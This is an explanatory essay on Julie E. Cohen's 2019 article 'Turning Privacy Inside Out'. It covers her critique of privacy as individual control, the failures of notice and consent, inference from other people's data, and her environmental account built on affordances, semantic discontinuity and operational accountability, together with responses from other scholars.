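# Julie E. Cohen's "Turning Privacy Inside Out" (2019) and privacy as a structural condition

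## Privacy as control and Cohen's alternative before 2019

*Turning Privacy Inside Out* is an article by Julie E. Cohen, a professor of law and technology at Georgetown University. It opened *The Problem of Theorizing Privacy*, a January 2019 symposium issue of the Tel Aviv journal *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*. Cohen argues that privacy law fails because it starts from individuals and their control over information. She argues that it should start instead from the social and technical conditions in which people become individuals.

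### The theory she rejects

The American legal scholar Alan Westin gave the standard definition of privacy in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) as the claim of individuals, groups and institutions to decide for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them. The legal philosopher Charles Fried refined the idea in his article *Privacy* (1968). Nobody knows what a man alone on a desert island is doing, but Fried observed that we would speak of the man's privacy only as a joke, because he has no one to whom he could grant or refuse that knowledge. Fried argued that this power matters because friends and lovers tell each other things they keep from everyone else, and a person who can keep nothing back has nothing of this kind to give.

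If privacy is control over what others know about oneself, the law protects it by requiring notice and consent. A firm gives notice by disclosing what data it collects and what it does with them, and the user either consents or goes elsewhere. Once the user consents, there are no further grounds for objection under the theory of privacy as control, even if the firm knows a great deal, because the user decided that it should. The model is attractive because no official has to judge which disclosures are good for people, and those who enjoy publicity may have it.

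Governments widely adopted the model. The Canadian government said in the 1990s that notice and consent "are the core values in any personal information code". *Traditionalist Approach to Privacy* cites this statement alongside similar ones from the US Federal Trade Commission, the White House and the European Parliament. In *What Privacy Is For*, Cohen (2013) traces the American version of the model to negative liberty, the idea that freedom means the absence of interference with a person's choices.

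Daniel Susser, in *Information Privacy and Social Self-Authorship* (2016), thinks control theorists are right that people value having a say in how others know them, but wrong to suppose that people exercise it merely by limiting access to information. Cohen disagrees with control theorists more fundamentally, about how they understand the person who is supposed to do the controlling.

### From autonomy to the socially formed self

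Before Cohen became a critic of autonomy, she defended privacy on liberal grounds. In *Examined Lives* (2000), she responded to four arguments that data processors and their allies used against regulation, based on property, free choice, the value of true information, and free speech. She replied that all four appeal to individual liberty while turning individuals into objects of other people's trades, and that all four hide a political choice about who gets power over information. She argued that people need certain conditions to develop and exercise "autonomy in fact", including some freedom from monitoring, scrutiny and categorization by others.

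The words "in fact" already suggest a departure from the control theory, since a capacity that depends on conditions is not one that people automatically have. Cohen (2001), in *Privacy, Ideology, and Technology*, made this argument against the legal writer Jeffrey Rosen, who held that people whom others judge out of context suffer an injury to their dignity but remain free to think and act as they please. Cohen doubted that they remain free. Lenders, insurers and marketers judge people to decide what terms to offer them, and people respond to the information they see and to the way others treat them. Over time this changes their habits and beliefs, so that predicting behavior gradually becomes shaping it. Some predictions are also self-fulfilling; for example, an applicant whom no insurer will cover finds it hard to become insurable.

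In *Privacy, Visibility, Transparency, and Exposure* (2008), Cohen added that surveillance observes people and also creates the categories they are placed in. Nobody is a "soccer mom" or a "no-fly" passenger until an institution defines that category. This makes it harder to argue that the problem with a profile is its failure to match a fully formed self with a fixed set of facts.

The break came with *Configuring the Networked Self* (2012), a book on copyright, privacy and network design. Cohen defined privacy there as "an interest in breathing room to engage in socially situated processes of boundary management", and coined the term semantic discontinuity for the gaps between information systems that keep a person from being fully readable across them. The publisher's summary still promises people more control, but over the "boundary conditions" that govern flows of information rather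 than over each individual flow. In a 2019 footnote, Cohen placed the 2000 article within the "autonomy" framing and described the 2013 one as departing from it more definitely.

### What privacy is for

Cohen begins her 2013 article by asking why privacy loses whenever officials weigh it against security, efficiency or innovation. She blames the theory that people come with a ready-made capacity to choose. Under that theory, privacy only shelters this capacity, and losing privacy may discourage people from using some liberties but leaves the capacity intact. Privacy therefore seems inessential and keeps losing to goods that look urgent.

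Cohen argues that no ready-made self exists. People grow up inside relationships, practices and beliefs they did not choose, and they gradually distinguish themselves from others using the language and habits they find there. She draws on cognitive science, sociology and social psychology as well as philosophy. Social shaping constrains people without determining who they become, partly because they work around the rules they meet, often inventively, and partly because they encounter things nobody planned for them. Cohen calls both of these "play" and argues that the self forms in the gaps that social shaping leaves.

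Privacy keeps those gaps open. Boundary management is how people regulate, day to day, what others know of them and how close others come. They shut a door, tell a sister what they would not tell a colleague, or try out an opinion under another name. Breathing room is the space to do this, and Cohen uses the word "privacy" to mean that space. She gives the example of a plane passenger who confides in a stranger without supposing that he has also told his employer. A defender of control could reply that the passenger merely chose who would hear him, but he set no terms for what the stranger might do with the story. Those terms came from the setting, and Cohen wants the law to protect such settings.

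Cohen wants "play in the joints", so that personal development and shared values do not "proceed in lockstep". She does not claim that everything people do with this breathing room is admirable. Citing anonymous internet trolls, she leaves open whether some privacy claims deserve protection at all.

If this is right, lost privacy harms more than the person who loses it. Democratic citizenship requires habits of mind as well as the right to vote, and people have to learn these habits, which include tolerating discomfort and questioning their surroundings. Cohen points to American attempts to build democracies in the former Soviet Union, Afghanistan and Iraq, where institutions did not take hold on the schedule of a grant or a military campaign. Citizens now get much of their information through search engines and social networks, so the design of those systems helps determine which habits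 they form. Innovation also depends on privacy. People invent by tinkering and by coming across things they were not looking for, and a system that steers each person toward predictable purchases leaves less room for both. Cohen accepts that large-scale data analysis will improve climatology and epidemiology, but she objects to its use as a source of truth about people, under research agendas that firms keep secret.

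Some steps in Cohen's argument are better supported than others. Scholars in the disciplines she cites largely agree that selves form socially. Her claim that surveillance by firms weakens citizenship and invention is empirical, but she supports it mostly by argument. She calls the idea that innovation would go on unchilled "simply silly", but does not compare more and less heavily watched societies.

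### Modulation

Cohen's 2013 article calls the mechanism that is supposed to do this damage modulation. Cohen takes her definition of surveillance, attention that is "purposeful, routine, systematic and focused", from a 2006 report by the Surveillance Studies Network, a group of academics. Networked technology makes such attention continuous, persistent and present nearly everywhere, which allows it to become modulation. The quality and content of the attention then change continually in response to the behavior of the person under surveillance. That person may supply some of the inputs, but the changes proceed "according to logics that ultimately are outside the subject's control".

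A user of a video feed lingers for eight seconds on a clip about running shoes. The system logs the pause and adds two more running clips to the next batch, along with one about dieting to test her response. She watches the dieting clip to the end, so the system starts to record new things, such as whether she slows down at advertisements for supplements and at what price she taps. Within a month it holds a detailed record of her interest in dieting, which the feed itself helped to produce. She can adjust the feed by pressing a button marked "not interested", but the firm decides how much the button counts and whether the feed aims at her fitness, her viewing time or the firm's own sales. The feed combines surveillance with modulation, unlike a camera over a shop door, which runs the same way whoever walks in.

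Cohen stresses that people take part in modulation willingly, for the discounts and convenience, and that its power comes from being ordinary. She contrasts it with the Orwellian picture of a state that drills its subjects into obedience.

Cohen calls privacy the opposite of modulation. Modulation works best when it is seamless, so that no part of a person's conduct escapes adjustment, and opaque, so that the person cannot tell what is being adjusted or why. Privacy, as breathing room, requires slack between a person and the systems around her, so it can exist only to the extent that modulation stays "gap-ridden, transparent, and incomplete". Under the control theory, a user who reads a privacy notice, understands it, and sets her preferences carefully has exercised her privacy, but on Cohen's view she has given the system better information, which it will use to modulate her more precisely.

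Cohen used the term "modulation" in 2013, but it does not occur in *Turning Privacy Inside Out*. There she argues mainly in other terms and writes, for instance, of disrupting information flows to frustrate "seamless legibility and manipulation". Her 2013 definitions of surveillance and of privacy as breathing room are almost unchanged in the later paper.

### Is the socially formed self illiberal?

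Anita Allen, a philosopher and privacy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, asked in a March 2012 post on the law blog Concurring Opinions whether the book's view of the self was illiberal. This is a fair worry, since liberal rights protect people's choices because those choices are their own. If culture shaped the people choosing, it is less clear why the law should defer to their choices rather than to the ones a well-meaning regulator would prefer them to make.

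Cohen replied in 2013 that "if not liberal, then illiberal" is a poor way to reason, and called her position postliberal. She drops the liberal self's detachment from body and relationships. She keeps its critical independence, commitment to reason and cosmopolitanism as ideals that people approach under favorable conditions but never fully reach. This refutes the charge that she is hostile to liberal values. But she then needs a reason to prefer critical independence to, say, contentment, because she can no longer derive that preference from the nature of persons. By 2019 Cohen acknowledges this, writing that "Privacy must be chosen", along with the other commitments a society makes.

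### Does being watched make people timid?

William Simon, a law professor at Columbia, made a different criticism in Boston Review. He disputed Cohen's claim in the 2000 article that constant monitoring pushes choices toward the bland and the mainstream. He cited the urban writer Jane Jacobs, who thought that "eyes on the street" made neighborhoods lively. Strangers who can see one another feel safe enough to go out and try new things, and they step in against danger without judging harmless oddity. Simon argued that electronic surveillance can offer much the same combination of safety and tolerance, and that it may even have a "warming effect" on speech where it restrains private violence and harassment.

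Cohen's earlier work supplies part of a reply. In 2001 she described commercial monitoring as intended to judge people, so that a firm knows what price or terms to offer them. Jacobs's neighbors are also visible to the people they watch, and they forget most of what they see. Simon himself allowed that the two kinds of watching are not precisely the same. He also reads *Pride and Prejudice* as a lesson in giving up control over one's image, since Darcy grows only once Elizabeth Bennet tells him how she sees his character. This argument counts against Westin and Fried, but it does Cohen less harm than Simon may have intended. She could accept it entirely, because she thinks selves develop through unplanned encounters.

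In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents on mass internet monitoring by the US National Security Agency, which gave researchers a way to study whether surveillance changes what people do. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney tracked monthly traffic to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the articles using keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views fell by about 20 percent after the disclosures, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Comparison sets of less sensitive articles showed no similar break. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a related pattern in Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. Searches fell most for terms that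 raters had judged sensitive both personally and with respect to the government, and health terms accounted for part of the drop.

These results count against the idea that people generally experience electronic observation as free of judgment. But Penney had only total page views, so he could not see who stopped reading or why, and other news may have changed interest in terrorism over the same months. Both studies also concern state monitoring that people had just learned about from the press, which is very different from observation on a familiar street. Simon's warming effect has some indirect support. In *When Law Frees Us to Speak* (2019), Danielle Citron and Penney reported survey evidence that laws against online harassment may make women more willing to speak and share online. They asked about a law rather than cameras, but the finding fits Simon's premise that fear of other private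 people also silences people.

The evidence for Cohen's 2000 claim, that people grow cautious when they know they are being monitored, is much stronger than the evidence for her 2013 claim about modulation. A chilling effect depends on people noticing surveillance and holding back. Modulation works on people who do not notice or do not mind, and it would typically lead them to click more, so a fall in traffic to articles about car bombs cannot show whether a feed has changed what its users want.

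## The 2019 article's case against individual control

*Turning Privacy Inside Out* criticizes the control theory in Part I. Cohen argues that the usual reasons for valuing privacy depend on social choices that their defenders rarely acknowledge, and that the legal tools meant to give people control over their data do not work. She grants that the tools fail partly because firms make money from data and have little motive to respect limits on it, and because talk of innovation encourages governments to leave firms alone. But she thinks that even a government determined to protect privacy would need different tools.

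### Reasons for valuing privacy

The most common defense of privacy is that it protects autonomy. But if selves form socially, as Cohen holds, anyone who appeals to autonomy still has to decide which influences on people to object to, and that is a judgment about what kind of society to have. Appeals to dignity have the same problem. A theorist can start from Kant's demand that we never treat people merely as means, but societies disagree about what dignity requires, including which activities people may watch or discuss.

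Other writers value privacy because it keeps some distance between the individual and society, which allows people to dissent. By citing the chilling effect, they accept that observation shapes behavior. Some of them then distinguish behavior conditioned by surveillance from the real person underneath, and Cohen asks how anyone could tell the two apart. Others say that privacy protects independence of mind, but valuing independent minds is itself a choice that a society makes. In a footnote, Cohen includes her own 2013 argument about citizenship among the theories she criticizes.

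A theorist might therefore drop the individual and defend privacy by its benefits to society. Cohen tests this approach by asking why employers shouldn't make job applicants disclose every foible and failing. One answer is that society would lose the contributions of rejected applicants. But jobs are scarce and few applicants are irreplaceable, so the loss might be small. The usual next answer is that screening tools such as personality tests are inaccurate and discriminatory. Cohen agrees, and thinks this is often reason enough to reject them. But she argues that anyone who would still object to the tools if these defects were fixed must be relying on beliefs about "the dignity and moral worth of human beings", which again base the defense of privacy on the individual.

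This argument is a little hasty. If applicants expected to have to disclose everything, they might avoid doctors, political meetings and risky ventures, and that would harm society even if the screening were perfectly accurate. Cohen could ask why that harm matters, and the answer would eventually mention persons, but so would the answer for almost any public policy. The example shows that social justifications for privacy need some idea of individual worth, but it does not show a contradiction, which is what Cohen calls all of these problems.

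Cohen concludes, more modestly, that nobody can derive a right to privacy from first principles, "like a sort of jurisprudential hypotenuse", so a society has to choose it. For the rest of the article she treats that choice as made. Her conclusion makes the control theory less attractive in one respect, because the theory seemed neutral about what is good for people, and deciding to protect individual choice is also a value judgment. But nothing in this half of her argument shows that judgment to be mistaken. A society could accept it and still choose privacy as control, so the case against control has to come from how it works in practice.

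### Notice and consent

Cohen finds the language of human rights inspiring and hard to dispute, but says it constrains nobody until someone translates it into specific rules. In the United States the main rule is notice and consent, and European law increasingly falls back on it. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, written after Cohen's article, reports that American privacy law still rests largely on notice and choice, and that the states now write most of it.

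Cohen argues that privacy notices are vague and lump together practices that a user might want to treat differently, such as remembering her settings, building a predictive profile of her and tracking her across devices. Firms often leave future uses open because they do not yet know what those will be. Better drafting could fix some of this, but it would do less to stop firms from steering users' choices. Marketers can present even truthful information in ways that get people to buy, and a firm that wants a user's consent both writes the privacy notice and designs the screen on which she answers.

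Firms use this power widely. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a manual inspection of consent notices on 300 news sites, which found manipulative designs on 297 of them. Users give the notices little attention. In one study that *Senseful Consense* (2026) reviews, 68 percent of users ignored or closed the cookie banner, 25.4 percent accepted everything, 5.3 percent rejected everything, and 0.4 percent opened the detailed settings.

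These figures don't show what people would have chosen on a fair banner. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) tested this experimentally in *Designing Consent*. They recruited American internet users to install a browser extension that showed one of six banner designs at random on each new site and carried out the user's choice where technically possible. Participants first visited sites the researchers had picked, then browsed as usual for a week. On a banner without any nudging, 65 percent accepted all cookies on the assigned sites and 61 percent in ordinary browsing. Hiding the "reject all" button behind an extra click reduced rejections by 17.8 percent and 9.4 percent respectively. Moving or recoloring the buttons had much less effect.

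Manipulation matters, but most people accept tracking without it. A survey that accompanied the experiment is stronger evidence against the consent model. It found that 52.2 percent of participants thought closing a banner without choosing would reject cookies, but most American sites treat it as acceptance. Closing the banner was also the second most common response in ordinary browsing. Many people will therefore have accepted cookies they thought they had rejected.

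In the 2026 version of the paper, Farronato and colleagues estimate that letting people set their preference once, in the browser, would improve their welfare 150 percent more than banning manipulative banners. This gives defenders of control some support, because a browser setting is still individual control, with fewer interruptions. But the researchers deliberately leave out the effects of one person's choice on other people, and Cohen's stronger objections concern those effects.

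### The right to an explanation

Consent might mean more if people understood what automated systems did with their data. Cohen considers a duty to disclose which information a system treats as significant and how a firm will use the results. When she wrote, lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already imposed this duty. She thought it would require new tools for auditing and explanation, skepticism toward firms that claim trade secrecy, and consumer laws that guarantee acceptable terms to people who decline to hand over information.

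The Court of Justice of the European Union has since settled much of the legal question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because she was deemed unable to pay in an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her that it had given certain sociodemographic data "equal weighting" and supplied a score that made her look very creditworthy. The score was inconsistent with the refusal, and the Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that the firm's information was false.

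The judges held that the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". A firm must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A formula or a detailed list of every step does not satisfy this duty, because most people could follow neither. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions that it would be more useful to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude such material outright.

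This addresses Cohen's worry about trade secrets better than she had reason to expect in 2019, but it also shows how much work an individual right can demand of the person who holds it. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favor in October 2019, the firm gave her nothing further, and more than five years later judges in Luxembourg were still deciding what it owed her. Her right to an explanation exists mainly so that she can contest the decision, and it does not oblige anyone to sell her a phone contract. Cohen cites scholars who doubt that explanations remedy what is really a complaint about unfair treatment, and the case gives them some support.

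The ruling also concerns a decision that a machine has already made, while Cohen's argument extends to people who must agree in advance to uses of their data. She expects fuller explanations to help them little. Many would respond to the added complexity by consenting to everything, and the law would then regard them as fully informed.

### Bans, purpose limits and inference

European law has two tools that look stronger than notice. It prohibits processing certain kinds of sensitive data, and its purpose limitation principle forbids firms to reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Cohen says firms routinely get around both by obtaining broad consent. Her more basic objection, which would apply to an honest firm too, is that machine learning systems estimate missing data from the data they have, so withholding a fact from them may achieve little.

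Cohen uses race as her example of a prohibition. A system barred from using race as a variable can still infer it from the media people consume or the hair products they buy. It can also rely on test scores or the distance to a new job, which reflect earlier discrimination. If a regulator instead forbids racially unequal results, the firm has to collect information about race to measure them, and the system may meet the target by placing a heavier burden on a smaller group, such as black men aged 18 to 25. Cohen concludes that only continual auditing and retraining can reduce the disparities, and that someone has to choose between competing definitions of fairness. Individual control does little to help with this and can get in the way, because auditors cannot measure racial disparities if people don't disclose their race.

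To examine purpose limitation, Cohen imagines a grocery chain that records what its customers buy. Sending them discount coupons for food might count as a compatible use. To prevent incompatible uses, the restriction would have to follow the data wherever anyone stored them and cover every later inference, including inferences from inferences. Someone would have to monitor firms' compliance, so enforcing control over data would "entail continuing and intensified surveillance". Cohen adds that such enforcement would still fail because nobody can foresee all the inferences.

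She supports this last claim by reasoning about how such systems operate, not by measuring how often purpose limits fail. Simpler limits are easier to enforce. An inspector wouldn't need to trace any inferences to check whether the chain had deleted its purchase records after a month. But a deletion rule would bind the chain regardless of what its customers want, and would give them no control.

The part of her argument about inference does not depend on how well anyone enforces the law, as an invented example shows. A grocery chain has studied 10,000 customers who agreed to share their purchases and told it whether they were pregnant. Two percent of them, or 200, were. Half of the pregnant customers, 100 people, bought ginger tea, dry crackers and unscented soap in the same week. Only 1 percent of the other 9,800 did so, which makes 98 people. A new shopper has no loyalty card, has refused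 every request for consent and has disclosed nothing about herself. She puts the three items in her basket. The chain's estimate that she is pregnant was 2 percent when she walked in, and it is now

(0.50 × 0.02) ÷ (0.50 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) = 0.0100 ÷ 0.0198 ≈ 51 percent.

The chain does not need her name to act on this, since the till can print a coupon for diapers at the bottom of her receipt. Her refusal kept her own record out of the study, but the chain learned the rates from other people. Even if a random half of those 10,000 customers had also refused, the chain would have counted about 50 pregnant and 49 other customers with the same basket and reached the same estimate. She could shop elsewhere or leave out the crackers, but she cannot know which purchases matter. The estimate will also be wrong for almost half of the shoppers who buy the three items, and they did not tell the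 chain anything either.

Salomé Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, builds her theory around this feature of data. She argues that the most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another, and apply what they learn to everyone who shares the relevant features. She calls the relation between a person and the firm that collects her data vertical, and the relations that data create among people horizontal. Consent and individual rights govern the vertical relation. The shopper's problem is horizontal, because she was affected by other customers' agreement, in which she had no part. Giving each customer a stronger veto over their own data would not change that, and it might obstruct good uses, such as helping a clinic detect dangerous pregnancies early. Viljoen therefore wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data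 to allow.

Viljoen differs from Cohen over what makes such inferences wrong. Cohen worries about the conditions in which people form themselves, but Viljoen thinks the wrong also lies in social relations that create or deepen inequality. In her view, a diaper coupon based on an estimate that a shopper is pregnant may be harmless, but an employer who used the same estimate to reject pregnant applicants would treat them unjustly, even if their self-development did not suffer.

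### Defenses of control

Michael Birnhack's *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* (2026) replies most directly to critics like Cohen. He says they reduce control to consent, then infer from consent's many failures that privacy should not mean control at all. In his view, control should continue after a firm has collected the data, through "data meeting points" where people encounter their data again and can act on them. CK's case is a fair illustration. Whatever she had agreed to beforehand, her right of access helped reveal that the firm's account of her score did not match how it had treated her, although this took her years.

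In *Re-reading Westin*, published in the same symposium issue as Cohen's article, Lisa Austin (2019) returns to Alan Westin's book, which is behind the control theory. Westin's much-quoted sentence about deciding what others learn is only the start of his definition. He also describes four states of privacy: solitude, intimacy, anonymity and reserve, the last of which depends on other people's tact. People move between these states and disclosure, but they can choose only a state that their surroundings make available. Austin compares this to a neighborhood whose shops sell no fresh fruit or vegetables. Residents still choose what to eat, but better nutritional labels would not solve their problem, and she thinks the same is true of better consent forms.

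Austin also shows how a consent rule can become ineffective. Canada's privacy commissioner judged Facebook's default settings by the reasonable expectations of Facebook users, which Facebook had done much to shape. Austin concludes that control over information is an inadequate account of privacy, even as a reading of Westin, so she is not defending the theory that Cohen attacks. But she still leaves the choice to the individual. She would rather give people strong protective defaults for sensitive information than forbid them to share it, because a person can have too much privacy as well as too little and is usually the best judge of the balance. She disagrees with Cohen mainly on this point, since Cohen is more willing to let society settle some of these questions in advance.

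Philosophers also defend control, but only as an account of what the word "privacy" means. In *Three Control Views on Privacy*, Leonhard Menges rejects the usual version, that having privacy means having a choice about what happens to one's personal data. He points to cases in which you lose such a choice but hardly any privacy. For example, you email distant friends to tell them you have fallen in love, but your housemate has secretly sabotaged the email service so that nobody can read the message. Menges proposes instead that a person has privacy when she is "the right kind of source" of any flow of data about her. Roughly, this means that if data about her flow, they flow because of her own wishes and beliefs. He leaves the details of "the right kind" open and expressly sets aside whether people can exercise control in practice.

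Menges's definition handles the grocery example rather well. The chain formed a view about the shopper's pregnancy without her wishing to tell it, so on his account she has plausibly lost some privacy. Her inability to prevent this does not count against defining privacy as control, because on that definition it is the reason she has less privacy.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that individual control is a poor tool for protecting privacy, which is different from the claim that control is the wrong definition of privacy. The evidence is strongest against site-by-site consent, where people misunderstand what they are agreeing to and designers can push them to agree. The browser setting suggests that some of these problems can be fixed, and weak enforcement may explain part of the rest. Inference from other people's data is harder to fix, because better choices by the shopper would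 not have affected the data that exposed her. Rights that people exercise later, like CK's, work better, but only for those who discover a problem and have the patience to pursue it.

None of this evidence, including the counts of clicks, bears much on whether privacy should be defined as control. The first half of Cohen's Part I criticizes reasons for valuing privacy, and someone who defines privacy as control could revise those reasons without changing the definition. Stav Zeitouni (2026), in *Information Privacy and the Critique of Control*, similarly separates the conceptual objection from the practical ones. She accepts that consent-based law is flawed but cites behavioral research to argue that people need a sense of control to form an identity and deal with others. She would understand control as a continuing negotiation of boundaries, which is close to what Cohen calls boundary management.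 They still disagree about who or what sets the terms of that negotiation.

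## Privacy as a property of the environment

In Part II of her article, Cohen answers that the environment sets most of those terms, so a theory of privacy should start there. She draws on the psychology of perception. People looking at a picture almost instantly pick out one part as the figure and treat the rest as the ground, or background, but they can learn to reverse the two, as with the drawing that shows either a vase or two faces. Privacy theorists have made the individual their figure and mostly taken the surrounding society and physical world for granted. Cohen wants to reverse this and study the conditions that produce "sufficiently private and privacy-valuing subjects".

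If a society shapes how much its members care about privacy, as the phrase "privacy-valuing" implies, then a survey in which people say they are content with surveillance proves little, because people who grew up under surveillance may have learned to be content. This protects Cohen's theory from an easy objection but also makes it harder to test.

### Why prediction feels creepy

People often find it creepy when a machine guesses what they want. In Cohen's view, something is creepy when people cannot tell which category it belongs to, especially when it seems both alive and not alive, and it need not be threatening. A predictive system is plainly a machine, but it learns and responds in ways that people associate with living things. Cohen thinks creepiness is a more precise complaint than defenders of data processing suggest. They say it is too vague to guide policy and that the feeling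 will fade with familiarity.

Cohen thinks this matters because people need other people to form a self. Hildebrandt's *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), in the same symposium issue, sets out a similar view. People learn who they are partly by imagining how others see them, and partly by resisting what they imagine. Hildebrandt borrows the philosopher George Herbert Mead's example of a basketball player who has to sense what the other players expect of her while they do the same with her. Cohen argues that nobody can do this with a predictive system, because its perspective is too alien to imagine, and that people who deal with such systems all day therefore lose some of what they need to form themselves.

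Cohen thinks virtual assistants disguise the problem. In *Star Trek*, the crew call their machine "computer", which reminds them that it is a tool for human purposes. Siri and Alexa have personal names, and people address each as a single self, much as the astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey* address HAL, the ship's computer that turns on them. But the same assistant answers millions of households, and she calls the idea of a Siri or Alexa "who exists for us alone" an "insupportable fiction".

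Cohen argues all this without experimental evidence. The nearest recent studies do not test her claim directly, and they give it only limited support. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reports people's reactions to 215 inferences that a language model had drawn about them from their past conversations with it. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although most participants found at least one inference distressing. When an inference surprised them, they wondered how the system had reached it, what else it could infer, how long it would keep the result and what others might do with it. Most of these are worries about consequences, which Cohen says are not the source of creepiness. One participant, who compared the experience to having "a lens or a prism back into my own life", seems to have had little trouble using a machine's view for self-reflection, though Cohen could answer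 that this is the kind of self-formation that worries her.

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), people who saw accurate inferences about themselves cited the accuracy about twice as often to explain comfort (33.6 percent) as to explain discomfort (15.5 percent). This suggests that people don't find accurate AI inferences disturbing in themselves.

Research on the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at things that are almost human, fits part of Cohen's account. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* summarizes findings that people readily accept that machines can plan and compute but believe they cannot feel. A machine therefore confuses these categories when it appears to feel, but not when it predicts. This would support Cohen's point about assistants with names and personalities better than her point about prediction. The cause of the unease is also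 in dispute. *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology* lists difficulty in categorizing as one explanation, alongside two responses to threats (a subconscious fear of death and an instinct to avoid disease).

The rest of Part II does not depend on the creepiness argument, so someone who feels at ease with Alexa could still accept what Cohen says about the built environment.

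### Affordances

Privacy law long took certain facts about the physical world for granted. Nobody could watch everyone all the time, and two people could usually find somewhere to talk in confidence. Networked technology has changed these facts, and Cohen wants rights to take account of what environments make possible.

Cohen uses the term affordance, which the psychologist James Gibson coined in the 1970s. An affordance is a use that an environment makes possible for a particular creature, whether or not the creature notices it. A meadow, for example, affords walking. Ryan Calo's *Can Americans Resist Surveillance?* (2016) gives the example of a cliff edge, which is dangerous to a dog and irrelevant to a bird. The edge is the same for both, so the affordance lies in the relation between the animal and its surroundings. The design theorist Donald Norman applied the idea to manufactured things,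 such as doors that show people whether to push or pull.

Designers can also remove affordances. People can sleep on a park bench until someone fixes dividers across the seat or contours it so that a sleeper rolls off. A commuter who sits there for five minutes may not notice the change, but a homeless person can no longer sleep there. A mobile phone makes it easy to reach people, but it also makes its owner easy to locate. Its maker can prevent the owner from hiding that location, or can offer the option in a setting that few people will find. Calo adds that affordances can be false, as when an animal runs for an escape route that isn't there. The close button on a cookie banner is also a false affordance, because many people wrongly think that clicking it refuses cookies.

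Writers disagree about how broadly to use the term "affordance". Hildebrandt begins her article with the sentence "Privacy is an affordance", and includes tactful friends and effective laws among the things that afford it. Calo treats law itself as an affordance. Cohen finds this broad usage "generally right but also not very precise". A doctor's office affords confidences almost entirely because of culture and law, rather than its furniture. Cohen prefers to keep the word for material things and to use other terms, such as "sociotechnical system", for arrangements that combine technology with business models and habits.

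### Three ways to look at one problem

Cohen compares her approach with two others using a single case, in which access to credit or jobs increasingly depends on systems that segment people by race or income. Lawyers who think in terms of liberty would focus on the discrimination and how much worse off it leaves some groups than others. The capabilities approach, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed, sets a minimum of resources that people need to use their rights. Its followers would ask whether the disadvantaged groups still have the credit or work they need. Cohen would examine the infrastructure that lets firms segment the market and escape oversight.

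Cohen does not develop the case, but an example shows what such an inquiry might involve. Suppose an online lender shows each visitor a personal offer. Applicants cannot see one another's terms, so they cannot tell that people in one district pay more, and if the lender keeps no record of the offers, a regulator cannot tell either. A ban on discrimination would already apply to this lender, and a guaranteed minimum loan would help some of its customers, but neither would make the pricing visible. A rule that lenders must store every offer in a searchable form would let inspectors see the pricing. The inspectors would still need an approach based on liberties or capabilities to explain why the segmentation is wrong, so affordances supplement those approaches more than they replace them.

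Cohen concludes that privacy is best described as "an environmental condition", together with entitlements to that condition. She applies this view to a European debate over whether data protection is a separate right or a way of carrying out the right to privacy, and answers that it is both and neither. The right to privacy is a liberty, but data protection concerns how systems collect, use and keep data, and she thinks it is "first and foremost a matter of design". She expects consent to keep failing as a basis for data protection because it belongs to the language of liberty.

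### Semantic discontinuity and operational accountability

Cohen derives two principles from this. The first is semantic discontinuity, her 2012 term for gaps between the systems that hold information about people and between the settings in which people live. In her view, people have more room to shape themselves when these gaps are larger and the connections across them weaker, so the barriers, breakdowns and failures of translation that an engineer would normally try to remove are useful.

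For example, a woman who is unhappy in her marriage sees a counselor, borrows two library books about divorce and looks up rents across town. The counselor's office, the library and the property site each hold a record of one of these steps. If a data broker joined the records, she might start to see advertisements for divorce lawyers before she had made up her mind, perhaps on a tablet she shares with her husband. While the records stay separate, she can consider leaving without anyone treating her as if she had already decided to.

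Hildebrandt's idea of the incomputable self helps explain why the broker's accuracy is irrelevant. She argues that any computation about a person could have been done in several ways, each producing a different identity, and that people exercise agency by finding their way among these possibilities. She does not claim that people have an inner core that computers cannot reach. A system can narrow a person's possibilities even when its inference is wrong, because others believe the inference and rearrange the person's surroundings accordingly.

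Cohen says that a sufficient amount of semantic discontinuity is "indispensable to human wellbeing", but does not say how much is sufficient. Some gaps do harm, such as when hospital doctors cannot see what another clinic has prescribed. Legislators would need a way to distinguish gaps that protect self-development from those that are merely bad record-keeping, and the principle alone does not provide one.

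Operational accountability is about the information that does flow. It starts from a right that Hildebrandt proposed in a 2015 book, "the right to co-determine how we will be read". Cohen likes the prefix "co-" because nobody can wholly determine how other people and machines interpret them. She thinks it would be dishonest to promise people that much control, but they can expect to have a say.

Cohen prefers the name "operational accountability" because "co-determination" could easily come to mean another consent form, on which each user separately approves how a firm profiles her. Operational accountability requires organizations to explain their systems adequately to users and communities, take responsibility for the results, and give the people affected a say in the conditions under which systems read them. Cohen thinks this say will sometimes be more meaningful and effective if people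 exercise it together. She cites an earlier essay in which Lisa Austin argued that some ordinary commercial and civic relationships are about power and cannot usefully be described as matters of individual choice.

A collective say could help the grocery shopper whose pregnancy the chain estimated from other customers' data. She could not withdraw those data, but the customers together could forbid the chain to estimate pregnancy. But most shoppers might like the coupons and never be harmed by the estimates, and they could outvote the few who are. Cohen leaves open how to balance people's say against system-wide protections such as semantic discontinuity, so it is unclear whether a majority could vote to close the gaps that a minority depends on.

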